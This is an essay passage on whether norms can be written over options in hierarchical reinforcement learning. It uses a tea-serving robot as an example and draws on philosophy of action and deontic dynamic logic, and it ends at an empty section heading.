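# Norms over options in hierarchical reinforcement learning: can skills stand in for types of act?

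## What is an option, and why might a prohibition need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error what behaviour earns the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a second level of decision, in which the agent learns when to run each of a stock of longer routines, such as opening a door or crossing a room. Such a routine is called an option, or skill. Researchers introduced options mainly to make learning and planning faster, but options also bear on how to get a learned system to obey a norm (a statement that permits, forbids or requires something). Prohibitions are mostly about acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing much like an act.

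The household robots in *π0.5* (2025) show how wide the gap is. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The model outputs a list of 18 or 19 numbers 50 times a second. These numbers set target positions for the robot's two arms, their grippers and a torso that moves up and down, and target velocities for its wheeled base. Simple controllers track these targets, with no trajectory planning or collision detection. Many of the chores take two to five minutes, so one chore takes about 6,000 to 15,000 of these lists.

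No single motor command is the act of "carrying a cup over someone". A command that rolls the base forward and holds the right arm steady will take hot tea past a child's head in one room and move an empty gripper past a bookcase in another. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a similar pair of cases in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. Their robot arm must not move a cup of water above a laptop, but it may take a dry sponge along the same route. The seven joint velocities that command the arm could be identical both times, even though the object in the gripper is different.

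Cutting the stream into longer pieces does not help by itself. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor model that generates commands in chunks of 50, of which the robot executes 15 or 25 before switching to the next chunk. At 50 commands a second, that is 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of movement. The timing of the switch does not depend on what the robot is doing, so it may come halfway through lifting the cup.

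Prohibitions of this kind already matter in robotics. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robots controlled by general-purpose AI models and found that one, controlled by GPT-6 Astra, carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Their scoring counts carrying a knife over a person's hand as harm even if the knife never falls. Ordinary collision avoidance would miss such cases. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) points out that when a robot carries water near a laptop, the main hazard is a spill from above, which can happen without the cup touching anything.

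### States, actions, policies, rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in discrete steps, and at each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$. For a household robot, the state would include its joint positions, what its gripper holds, the temperature of the tea and where everyone in the room is. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and the agent's present action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the MDP as the special case in which the agent observes the state in full. This is an idealisation, since a real robot has only camera images and joint readings, which may not show that the tea is hot.

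A primitive action $a_t$ is what the agent outputs at a single step. A board game has finitely many primitive actions. For the robot, a primitive action is a vector of 18 or 19 real numbers that vary continuously, so the possible actions can't be listed.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of taking each primitive action in each state. In current robots, the policy is a large neural network (π0.7 has about five billion parameters), so nobody can find out what it will do with a cup of tea by reading its parameters.

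The reward $r_{t+1}$ is a number that arrives one step after each action. The agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V^\pi(s) = E\{r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s\},$$

as large as possible, where the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer who dislikes some behaviour can subtract reward for it. But a penalty works as a price, and an agent that stands to gain enough will pay it. People who forbid something usually mean more than that.

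### The option triple

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) sought the smallest extension of this setting that would allow courses of action lasting many steps. They proposed the option, a triple $o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ chooses primitive actions while the option runs. We will call it the "low-level controller", because we will soon add a second policy above it. The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability $\beta(s)$ that the option stops on reaching state $s$. Their example is an option called open-the-door. Its initiation set includes only states in which there is a door, its controller reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and its termination condition ends the option when the door is open.

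An option, in the words of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "is not just a label". It includes the controller that moves the robot's arm, which is easy to forget when the option has a name, like open-the-door, meant for human readers.

Consider a mobile robot that serves drinks in a flat. Its owners have given it one prohibition: it must not carry hot drinks within 30 cm of a person. Its three skills might look like this.

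| Skill | May start when | Controller | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup to the table | the robot is in the kitchen with the cup in its gripper | drives to the table, keeps the cup level, sets it down | the cup is on the table, or the robot has dropped it |
| Wait | always | holds base and arms still | five seconds have passed |
| Return to the kitchen | the robot is outside the kitchen and its gripper is empty | drives to the kitchen | the robot is in the kitchen |

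The definition has to be extended slightly to cover "wait". This option's stopping rule depends on how long it has been running, which the current state does not include. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose controller and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

At step 0 of an example run, the robot stands in the kitchen with a full cup. A second policy, the high-level policy, chooses among the options whose initiation sets contain the present state, and it picks "carry the cup to the table". The controller reads the state and outputs its first vector. A fiftieth of a second later, the robot is in a new state, a few millimetres nearer the door. The termination probability $\beta$ is 0 in this state, so the option continues and the controller outputs a second vector without any input from the high-level policy.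 After about twenty seconds and 1,000 vectors, the cup is on the table, $\beta$ equals 1, and the option ends. The high-level policy can now choose again, and it sends the robot back to the kitchen.

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), the option's policy likewise takes control of a car and supplies the primitive action at every time step until the option terminates. Each run of an option lasts a random number of steps $T_o$ and produces a sequence of states and actions, written $s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, a_{T_o-1}, s_{T_o}$ in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026). Whatever the robot did to the people in the flat is part of such a sequence.

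### Decisions that take time

The high-level policy treats those twenty seconds as a single action that starts in one state and ends in another. Every action in an MDP takes exactly one step, so this is instead a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which actions take varying amounts of time. An SMDP needs a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state-action pair, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it.

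Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP, together with any fixed set of options on it, gives an SMDP, provided that the agent selects only among those options and runs each one to termination. This holds because, once an option has started in a given state, its controller, its termination condition and the dynamics of the MDP together determine the probabilities of where and when it will end and with how much reward, regardless of what happened before it started. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) use the term call-and-return for running each option to termination, and they note that the SMDP description fails once something can interrupt an option midway.

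An agent that plans at this level needs a forecast of what each option will do. This forecast, the option model, has two parts. The first is the expected discounted reward collected while option $o$ runs from state $s$:

$$r^o_s = E\{r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\},$$

where $k$ is the random number of steps the option takes. The second is the discounted distribution of the states in which it ends:

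$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s', k)\, \gamma^k,$$

where $p(s', k)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps.

As an invented example, suppose that "carry the cup to the table" ends with the cup on the table after 1,000 steps with probability 0.9, and that otherwise the robot drops the cup after 400 steps. Let $\gamma$ be 0.999, let the only reward be 1 for a delivered cup, and treat "delivered" and "dropped" as single states. The expected reward is about 0.33. In the second part, the entries are also about 0.33 for "delivered" and about 0.07 for "dropped". They do not add up to one because each entry combines how likely an outcome is with how long it takes to arrive. The model has no entry for the states in between, so it would reflect the robot passing 10 cm from someone's face only if that changed the reward.

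With a model for each option the agent can compute how well it can do from any state using only the options in a set $\mathcal{O}$:

$$V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s) = \max_{o \in \mathcal{O}_s} \Big[ r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'} V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s') \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{O}_s$ contains the options available in $s$. The gain in speed can be large. Sutton and colleagues tried it on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The four primitive actions were one-cell moves that went astray a third of the time, and eight options each led from a room to one of its two hallways. The goal was one of the hallways. Planning with one-cell moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. With the hallway options every state had an accurate value after two rounds, and in any given state the planner had only two options to compare.

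### Norms over the short list

The proposal is to write norms over options rather than motor commands. Formally, forbidding a skill in a state $s$ means deleting it from $\mathcal{O}_s$. The equation above still holds, with the maximum taken over the remaining skills, and the agent plans the best course it can with them.

The robot in the flat now chooses among three skills instead of a continuum of commands, and its owners can read each skill's name and cross it out to forbid it. Klissarov and colleagues note that people find it hard to interpret forces at a robot's joints but can understand skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". They suggest that such skills could serve as an interface for AI alignment. Skills may also leave less to supervise, by reducing hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions.

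The obvious alternative to prohibiting options is to translate each prohibition into forbidden regions of the state space. Brunke and colleagues use a language model to list the unsafe relations between the held object and the things in the scene, software to turn "above the laptop" into a three-dimensional shape, and a filter to adjust the joint velocities so that the gripper stays out of it. All of these components have to work for the rule to hold. Removing an option from the agent's list requires almost no extra machinery, if the list contains options that match the prohibited acts.

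The definition of an option does not guarantee that options are the size of act a prohibition names, or that there are few of them. Sutton and colleagues' examples include picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city, but also muscle twitches and joint torques. They deliberately count any primitive action as an option that lasts one step, so that planning can treat long and short courses of action alike. Whether an option is a type of act at all is a further question. Klissarov and colleagues also allow uncountably infinite sets of options, and a skill of the form "drive to point $x$", with one option for every point on the floor, would again give a continuum of choices.

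The one-step options cause a more practical difficulty. If the high-level policy can also choose primitive actions directly, prohibiting "carry the cup to the table" has no effect, because the agent can still carry the cup there one primitive action at a time. The proposal therefore needs an agent that can choose only its named skills. That restriction reduces performance. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, so they put the one-cell moves back in. A designer whose robot keeps stopping just short of the table will also be tempted to restore its primitive actions.

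There was doubt from the start about what an option's description covers. In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, the technical report that preceded the 1999 article, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998) admitted that it was not at all clear what "a course of action" or "its consequences" meant. They observed that going to the library soon results in being outdoors and walking, and later in being indoors and reading. The option model resolves this for planning by keeping only the end state and total reward, but a prohibition may apply to what happens along the way, such as the walk.

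The robot's one rule forbids carrying hot drinks within 30 cm of a person, but no skill on its list matches that act exactly. The closest is "carry the cup to the table". If the owners remove that skill, the robot can't bring tea to anyone, even people sitting well away from its path. If they keep it, the controller chooses the route and may carry a hot drink too close to someone while performing a permitted skill, a problem known as leakage.

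## Is an option a type of act?

"Carrying a hot drink within 30 cm of a person" is a type of act, which the serving robot can do today and again tomorrow. Each instance is an act token. A prohibition names a type, but whoever enforces it deals with tokens. Goldman (1994), in *Action and Crime*, points to the rule in the United States Constitution that nobody may be tried twice for the same offence. The rule has to mean the same offence token, because otherwise a person who had served a sentence for one theft could steal again without fear of trial.

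A prohibition can work only if the act it names is repeatable, people can count its instances, and the agent can either do it or refrain from it. Each instance must also fall under the description in the norm. For example, a law against driving on the wrong side of the road applies to a drive because the car was on the wrong side, however the driver thought of the trip.

Options are repeatable, since the robot can run "carry the cup to the table" every morning. Two runs may take different routes, just as two thefts may differ in most of their details.

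Counting runs is nearly as easy. Every run starts at one step and stops at another, so the robot's software can keep a log. But the total depends on how the designer has divided up the behaviour. Sutton and colleagues allow a designer to compose any two options into a new one, which runs the first until it stops and then runs the second. A robot with a composed skill called "serve tea" would log one run where the robot in the flat logs two, a carry and a return. The number of runs may also differ from the number of breaches. If the robot takes hot tea past two people on one trip, it has arguably broken its rule twice in a single run. Goldman counts two offences in a similar case, taken from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, in which a man kills two people with one shot.

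The high-level policy can also refrain from a skill, provided that it has another to choose. In the flat it always does, because "wait" may start in any state. Without "wait", a robot standing in the kitchen with a full cup would have only one available skill, and forbidding it would leave the policy with nothing to select. The owners need only that the run happens if the policy selects the skill and doesn't happen if it selects another. This is a minimal kind of choice, since nothing in the definition of an option requires the robot to have reasons, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* mostly treats intentional action as an exercise of reason.

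The difficulty is that the log entry reads "carry the cup to the table", while the rule is about hot drinks close to people. Whether a run that fits the first description also fits the second depends on how an act relates to the true descriptions of it, and philosophers have disagreed about that for decades.

### One act or several?

The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is working the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water, which he knows is poisoned. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's retelling, someone asks him why he is moving his arm up and down, and he answers that he is operating the pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he wants to pump water. Asked why again, he says he wants to poison the people in the house, whose deaths he thinks will bring about world peace. His vigorous pumping may also frighten a squirrel, which is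 not part of his plan.

Anscombe asks whether there are as many actions here as descriptions, and answers that there is one action, which is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, gives another of her cases. A man saws an oak plank that belongs to Smith. Sawing Smith's plank is the same action as sawing the plank, even if he doesn't know whose it is.

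Donald Davidson held the same view. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Action* entry states it as the general thesis that if a person does one thing by doing another, she performs only one act. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a burglar, which he counts as a single act. He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

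Goldman thinks there are several acts. He holds that an act token is an instance of exactly one act type, so alerting the burglar and flipping the switch are different tokens. He argues from the principle that identical things share all their properties. Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. If putting Dolly to sleep and waking Molly were the same act, then Ned's putting Dolly to sleep would cause Molly to wake. That seems false, since Dolly's falling asleep has nothing to do with Molly's waking. The relation we express with the word "by" connects the acts. Ned puts Dolly to sleep by playing the piano, and he plays the piano by moving his hands. Goldman draws the acts as a tree, with the bodily movement at the root and the other acts branching upward from it.

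Both accounts have awkward consequences. Goldman's seems to imply that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has done three pumpings. Goldman answers a parallel objection about a kiss by saying that only one token is of the type "kissing", and that the kissing tenderly and the kissing on the cheek are tokens of other types. Anscombe's account identifies the man's moving his hands with his poisoning the inhabitants, so if he moved his hands before he poisoned them, he moved his hands before he moved his hands. One reply is that such sentences sound wrong but are true, like the sentence "He married his widow" said of a dead man. Beardsley (1975) takes one of the positions in between in *Actions and Events*, counting doing a thing and doing it slowly as one act, but counting an act as distinct from a further act that it causally generates.

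Suppose a single run of "carry the cup to the table" lasts 1,000 motor commands. For about 40 of them, the arm holds hot tea 20 cm above the head of a child sitting on the floor beside the sofa. At the end, the robot's base stands across the balcony door while the gripper sets the cup down. An onlooker could truthfully say that the robot carried a cup to the table, that it carried hot tea over a child, and that it blocked a door.

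For Anscombe and Davidson, the robot has done one thing, and all these descriptions are true of it. (The pump example is slightly different, because the man pumps and poisons with the same strokes, whereas the tea is above the child for less than a second of a twenty-second trip. But "carried hot tea over a child on the way to the table" is true of the whole trip.) The owners have permitted this act under one description and forbidden it under another, so whether it was permitted depends on how it is described.

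Goldman's account is simpler: the robot performs several acts, which form one tree and all start from the same stream of motor commands. The owners permitted the carrying and forbade the passing over the child. This fits how the law counts offences. In Goldman's example, a driver who is drunk, speeding and on the wrong side of the road commits three offences in one drive. A larger unit is sometimes needed in law too, since a person who throws one punch should not be punished separately for battery and aggravated battery. Goldman suggests that "the same act" can then mean either the bodily movement at the root or the whole tree.

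A run of an option looks much like this larger unit. It is an episode with a beginning and an end, and the robot may do several things through it. The option is named after one of them. Whether we follow Anscombe or Goldman affects how many breaches we count, but on either view we still have to find out what else was true of the run, or what else the robot did through it.

A permission attached to the name is therefore provisional. Goldman mentions a proposal by the philosopher Holly Smith about how wrongness spreads through an act-tree. Uttering some words is not wrong in itself, but if a speaker tells a lie by uttering them, the utterance may inherit wrongness from the lie. If the speaker's breath also frightens away a mosquito, frightening the mosquito does not inherit that wrongness. On this proposal, the robot's carrying in the flat becomes wrong on the occasion when the robot passes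 tea over a child by doing it. Blocking the door is on a separate branch and is judged by whatever rule there is about doors.

The high-level policy selected "carry the cup to the table" and had no skill called "pass tea over a child" to select, so someone might object that the robot only chose to carry the cup. *Intention*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a familiar case of this kind, in which Oedipus, in one action, struck a person intentionally and his father unintentionally. The distinction may bear on blame, but it doesn't help the owners, who wanted the tea to stay away from the child whether or not the robot chose to carry it over them.

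### When are two runs the same skill?

If the owners forbid a skill, they need to know which future runs the ban covers. Strictly, an option is its three components, so changing any of them gives a different option. If an engineer retrains the controller and its parameters shift slightly, the robot has a new skill, and the ban on the old one no longer applies. The owners wouldn't want the ban to lapse this way, so they need a looser test for what counts as the same skill. They could go by the skill's label, controller or result.

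If the ban follows the label, it still applies to the retrained robot, which has a skill called "carry the cup to the table". But that label covers both a robot that moves at walking pace with the cup level and one that swings its arm across the room so that tea spills. People often forbid a manner of acting while permitting the act, as a speed limit forbids driving too fast but not driving. Goldman would treat gentle and violent carrying as different types of act, as he does saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly. Beardsley would say that a violent carrying is a carrying done violently. On either view, if the owners delete the label to forbid violent carrying, they lose gentle carrying too.

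Comparing controllers is the wrong way to tell types of act apart, though it may look like a firmer basis because engineers can compare two sets of parameters. A loose philosophical precedent is David Charles's interpretation of Aristotle, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, on which acts differ when they exercise different capacities. Moving one's hands and moving them quickly exercise the same capacity, while poisoning someone exercises others. The difficulty for that view is to say when two capacities are the same without first deciding when two acts are. Engineers can avoid this difficulty by comparing parameters, but the comparison can separate controllers that perform the same type of act. Suppose the robot has one controller for carrying a cup with its left arm and another for its right. If the owners deleted only the left-arm controller to stop the robot carrying tea over the child's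 head, it could still do so with its right arm.

The opposite mismatch occurs when one controller performs many types of act. In a model such as π0.5, one neural network performs all the chores, and a written instruction selects which one. If the network alone is the controller, the robot has a single skill, and the owners can forbid only everything or nothing. If the instruction is part of the controller, the robot has as many skills as there are instructions, and the test by controller then distinguishes skills by their labels.

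The remaining possibility is to group runs by their result, so that two runs would belong to the same skill if both end with the cup on the table. This correctly groups the left-arm and right-arm runs together, but it also groups a trip round the sofa with a trip over the child. Ordinary act types often separate courses of action that end alike, as buying a bicycle and stealing one do. Aristotle's distinction between making and acting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, helps to explain the mismatch. A making, such as fixing a fridge, succeeds if its product comes about, whereas the success of keeping a promise lies in the doing itself. The termination condition of "carry the cup to the table" tests for a product, but the prohibition concerns the carrying itself.

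Requiring all three to match does not solve the problem. The same controller, running under the same label, may carry the cup by the same route to the same place on Monday and Tuesday. If the child is sitting on the floor beside the sofa only on Tuesday, then only Tuesday's run counts as carrying a hot drink over a person. The difference depends on where the child is, which is a fact about the occasion and not about the skill.

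### Any stretch of behaviour can be an option

The formal definition of an option admits single motor commands and any slice of a longer routine, as well as the skills used as examples so far, which a person would recognise as things to do. For instance, commands 137 to 212 in the run of 1,000 commands move the cup from one point over the carpet to another. A designer could make this stretch an option by letting it start only in the state the robot was in at command 137, keeping the same controller, and stopping it after 76 commands, which semi-Markov options allow. A run of 1,000 commands contains 500,500 unbroken stretches, and a designer could do the same with every one of them. Composition then adds further options by joining stretches end to end.

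Sutton and colleagues wanted this generality, and said they were not committing to any particular approach to hierarchy. The mathematics works as well for "command 137 to command 212" as for "carry the cup to the table". A designer who prefers the second does so because planning with it is quicker or because people have a use for the phrase. Those are good reasons, but they come from outside the formalism and have little to do with what the owners want to forbid.

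### Are human act words any better?

A defender of norms over options can reply that this standard is unfair, because human conduct isn't already divided into units either. Michael Thompson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, considers a person who intentionally pushes a stone from one place to another. That person also intentionally pushed it to the halfway point, and to the point halfway to that, and so on without end. There seems to be no smallest act. A robot does have a smallest act, the motor command, but engineers choose how long it lasts.

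Human acts have no clear boundary either. Friggieri quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin asking what "an or one or the action" is, and notes his remark that we can count an indefinitely long stretch of consequences as part of an act. Anscombe herself asks when the man at the pump does the poisoning. Courts have had to answer similar questions, and Goldman reports that their answers depend on the purpose. They date a killing to the bodily movement when deciding whether the killer intended the death at the time of the killing, and to the victim's death when deciding whether too much time has passed to prosecute.

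Ordinary people don't count acts consistently either. Joseph Ulatowski ran experiments on how people tell one action from another, and found that their answers varied with whether the outcomes were morally good or bad. He concludes that it seems a mistake to assume that one account of individuation fits every case. If so, people may have no fixed way of counting acts for a list of skills to match. They still manage to forbid acts, though, and often enough they punish the right ones.

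The defender can also argue that, since the formalism lets designers define options however they like, they can define them to match the distinctions in the norms. The theory in *Action Individuation* (Maher, 2011) would support this. Maher argues that actions are distinguished by their normative role, meaning what licenses them and what they license in turn. Most accounts instead use descriptive features, such as when and where actions happen or what they cause. A designer who followed Maher's theory would replace "carry the cup to the table" with two skills, "carry the cup, keeping 30 cm from everyone" and "carry the cup past someone". The owners could then forbid the second by name.

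This is a good reply, and it may be enough for a robot with a few stable rules. It shows that human act types have no sharper boundaries than options do. But it reverses the original proposal, in which the skills would supply the acts and the norms would follow. Here the designer starts from the norms and must already know which stretches of behaviour count as carrying a drink past someone. The skill's name must also be accurate, and "carry the cup, keeping 30 cm from everyone" is accurate only if the controller actually keeps that distance.

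The number of skills grows quickly too. If the rules depend on whether the drink is hot, whether the robot passes close to a person and whether it blocks a door, a designer who wants a separate skill for every combination needs eight versions of "carry". Ten such yes-or-no distinctions would require 1,024. The owners may also add a rule next month that no skill on the list reflects. A designer can revise the list, but if the robot learned its own skills, nobody drew their boundaries with a norm in mind.

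Human act words handle new rules better than options do because people apply the words to the conduct itself. A police officer who sees a car on the wrong side of the road can report wrong-side driving, although the driver never selected a manoeuvre by that name, and a legislature can create a new offence without first giving drivers a new skill. Act words are loose, but this does little harm as long as somebody can look at what happened and argue over whether the word fits. A list of options provides no way to classify conduct like this unless someone adds rules for what a stretch of behaviour counts as.

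Hand-designed skills give the owners a set of choices that they can count, permit and remove. But they don't give the owners the description they would use to judge a choice after the robot has carried it out. For example, when the robot carries the cup over the child's head, the log entry is "carry the cup to the table, completed", the same as it would be if the child had not been there.

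## What does it mean to permit or forbid a skill that takes many steps?

A run of "carry the cup to the table" passes through about 1,000 states. The owners' rule could apply to the last of these states, or to everything the robot does on the way. Logicians working on deontic dynamic logic faced the same choice a decade before Sutton and colleagues defined options. Their logic combines deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, with dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about what is true after a program has run. It can therefore express whether a long act made up of shorter ones is permitted.

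### Judging a run by its end state

Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on a definition he published in 1988. He borrowed an idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who had added a special proposition $V$ to logic, meaning that some rule stands violated. Anderson applied it to statements about how things are, and Meyer applied it to actions. If $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every execution of the action $\alpha$, then

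$$F\alpha = [\alpha]V.$$

An action $\alpha$ is forbidden ($F\alpha$) if every way of doing it leads to a violation state ($V$). It is permitted ($P\alpha$) if it is not forbidden, so $P\alpha = \neg F\alpha = \langle\alpha\rangle\neg V$, where $\langle\alpha\rangle$ means "after at least one execution of $\alpha$".

Now take a sequence, $\alpha$ and then $\beta$, written $\alpha;\beta$. Whatever is true after every execution of the sequence is true after every execution of $\beta$ that follows an execution of $\alpha$. Leaving aside some technical conditions, this gives

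$$F(\alpha;\beta) = [\alpha;\beta]V = [\alpha][\beta]V = [\alpha]F\beta.$$

For a sequence of a thousand actions, the formula would have a thousand boxes in front of a single $V$. It checks for a violation only after the last action, so the states in between don't affect the result.

Ron van der Meyden objected that this permits terrible acts. As Meyer retells the objection, his logic makes $\langle\alpha\rangle P\beta \rightarrow P(\alpha;\beta)$ valid. Let $\alpha$ be killing the president and $\beta$ be opening a door. If opening the door is permitted after the killing, then killing the president and then opening the door is permitted.

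One might answer that $V$ should still be true when the door opens, because the president is still dead. Pucella and Weissman give a version in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies* that is harder to answer this way. Suppose the law requires anyone who murders the president to go to jail. The state in which the murderer is in jail ought to count as good, since the law has been upheld. Meyer's definition then permits anyone to murder the president, provided that they go to jail afterwards.

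The robot's case is even worse, because a near miss usually leaves no trace. Once the cup is on the table, the flat looks the same whether or not the robot carried the tea over the child.

### Judging a run by every step

Van der Meyden's solution classifies the transitions between states instead of the states. Each transition is either permitted ("green") or forbidden ("red"), and a sequence is green only if every transition in it is green. Killing the president is a red transition, so any sequence that includes it is red, however it ends.

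The difference shows up in a model of the flat with only three states, in which each arrow stands for several hundred motor commands:

```
kitchen ------ round the sofa ------> table
   |                                    ^
   |                                    |
   +-------> tea over the child --------+
```

Let $V$ be true only in the middle state, and let the arrow into that state be red and the other two green. The robot could go round the sofa, carry the tea over the child, or break down while the tea is above the child.

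| Run | End-state reading | Path reading |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen → table | permitted | permitted |
| kitchen → over the child → table | permitted | forbidden |
| kitchen → over the child, then halt | forbidden | forbidden |

The end-state reading catches the robot only if it stops in the wrong place.

To check an option under the end-state reading, we test once whether $V$ is true in $s_{T_o}$, the state in which the option terminates after $T_o$ steps. The path reading requires testing every triple $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ from $t = 0$ to $t = T_o - 1$, or about 1,000 tests for one trip with the cup. A planner can predict the end-state result from the option model with little extra computation, but it can't predict the path result because the model leaves out the states in between.

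The logic also shows a problem with permitting a skill by its start and finish. In van der Meyden's models, a single named action may stand for a whole sequence of transitions, much as an option does. Pucella and Weissman had to drop this feature when they extended his logic so that rules could change. In their counterexample, an action runs from $s_1$ through $s_2$ to $s_3$, and an authority permits every transition from $s_1$ to $s_3$. The action starts and ends in the right places, but it is still forbidden because nobody has permitted its two actual transitions, $s_1$ to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. Pucella and Weissman think this result is right. If Alice may go from school to home, she may cycle or take a cab, but it doesn't follow that she may go by way of the docks, get drunk there and beat up her brother when she gets home. Similarly, permission to get the cup from the kitchen to the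 table does not cover every route between them.

The path reading is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on how a designer has divided the behaviour into options. The robot's trip contains the same steps whether it is one option or ten in sequence, and it is permitted if all of those steps are. But some rules concern a stretch of behaviour in which no single step is wrong. For example, a robot may stand in a doorway for a moment but not for ten minutes. Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States*, accept that classifying whole paths would be more precise than classifying single transitions, though they classify only single transitions. A designer can often handle such a rule with single transitions by adding a timer to the state, so that the step that takes the timer past ten minutes is red.

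### Can a good step lead to a bad state?

The timer suggests a way to fix the end-state reading. Suppose the robot has a flag that switches on when tea passes over a person and never switches off, and $V$ is true whenever the flag is on. The state at the table then depends on the route, and Meyer's definition classifies the trip correctly. But something has to check every step to set the flag, so the end-state reading no longer avoids step-by-step checks.

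It also forbids everything the robot might do once the flag is on, including waiting, because every later action ends in a violation state. Kulicki and colleagues make the same objection using the example of an overdue debt. If having an overdue debt is a violation, Meyer's definition forbids the debtor to pay taxes, give flowers to a neighbour or even repay part of the debt, because the debt is still overdue afterwards.

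Marek Sergot and Robert Craven classify both states and transitions and link them by a weaker rule. *(C+)++* (Sergot, 2004) states this rule, the green-green-green constraint: if a transition $(s, \varepsilon, s')$, where $\varepsilon$ labels the action, is green and $s$ is green, then $s'$ must be green. Equivalently, a transition from a green state to a red one must be red. The constraint doesn't apply to transitions that start in a red state, so the debtor may buy flowers. It also allows a red transition to end in a green state, which Meyer's definition rules out.

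Kulicki and colleagues consider a building contract with a deadline. Unsafe work is forbidden, and so is any state in which an accident has happened or the deadline has passed with the work unfinished. A builder who works unsafely but finishes on time without an accident makes a red (forbidden) transition to a green (permitted) state. A builder who works safely but misses the deadline breaks no rule about how to work, but ends in a red state, and the constraint makes that transition red too.

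In the three-state flat, the constraint requires the arrow from the kitchen to the child to be red but doesn't fix the colour of the arrow from the child to the table. Green seems right for the second arrow, since a robot already holding tea over a child ought to move away.

For a run that starts in a green state, the constraint makes the path reading at least as strict as the end-state reading. If every step is green, then $s_1$ is green, so $s_2$ is green, and so on up to $s_{T_o}$. A run that ends in a red state must therefore include a red step. Suppose the owners also forbid blocking the balcony door. If the robot's base is across the door when it sets the cup down, we can detect the blocked door under either reading, but we can detect the violation involving the child only under the path reading.

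A robot that is already too close to someone is a harder case, because the constraint allows it to stay there. Kulicki and colleagues offer an optional addition, under which a step from one red state to another is itself red if the agent could instead have taken a green step to a green state. But the robot receives 50 commands a second. If the arm needs half a second to get clear of the child, no single command can take it to a green state until the very end, and until then the addition doesn't forbid it to linger. The owners would need a separate rule against lingering, such as one requiring the distance to the child to increase.

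### One clean run, or all of them

So far each verdict has been about a single run. Permitting a skill is a verdict about all the runs it might produce, and there are two obvious ways to define it. Van der Meyden (1990), in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, argued that applications such as legal information systems need at least two notions of permission. Pucella and Weissman write them as $Perm(\alpha)\varphi$, which is true if at least one green execution of $\alpha$ leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds, and $FreePerm(\alpha)\varphi$, which is true if every execution of $\alpha$ that leads to such a state is green. When $\varphi$ is trivially true, $Perm$ requires at least one green run, while $FreePerm$ requires every run to be green.

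Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. Free-choice permission lets someone choose any of the options offered. Dong (2017), in *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning*, traces the name to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who noted that someone told "you may work or relax" normally has permission to do either. Weak permission to do one thing or another means only that at least one of them is allowed. Gabbay, Gammaitoni and Sun (2013), in *The paradoxes of permission*, imagine a host who says that a guest may eat the cake or drink the coffee, but has forgotten which. A guest who picks one may pick the one that isn't allowed.

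In the small model, the skill "carry the cup to the table" has two routes, and only the one round the sofa avoids a violation. The skill is weakly permitted because one route is acceptable, but it is not free-choice permitted because the other is not. If permission means free choice and prohibition means that every run is a violation, the skill is neither permitted nor forbidden. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994), in *Contextual Permission*, count such gaps as an advantage because many ordinary actions are acceptable in some combinations and not in others.

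Weak permission requires only that a skill have some clean run, so it is useful to an agent that can choose that run. The high-level policy can't, because it selects only the skill and the controller then determines the route. If the owners want the policy's choice to be safe whatever happens next, they need a stronger notion of permission that requires every run to be clean.

Free-choice permission has its own well-known problem. Dignum and colleagues point out that if every way of firing a gun is permitted, then so is firing it while aiming at the president. To address this, they add an operator for doing an action and nothing else. The problem is less serious for an option, because its controller and the environment fix which runs are possible, whereas a person told that they may fire a gun could do it in countless ways the speaker never thought of. If we say that an option has free-choice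 permission, we are claiming that every one of its possible runs is permitted, which may well be false.

### The trouble with noise

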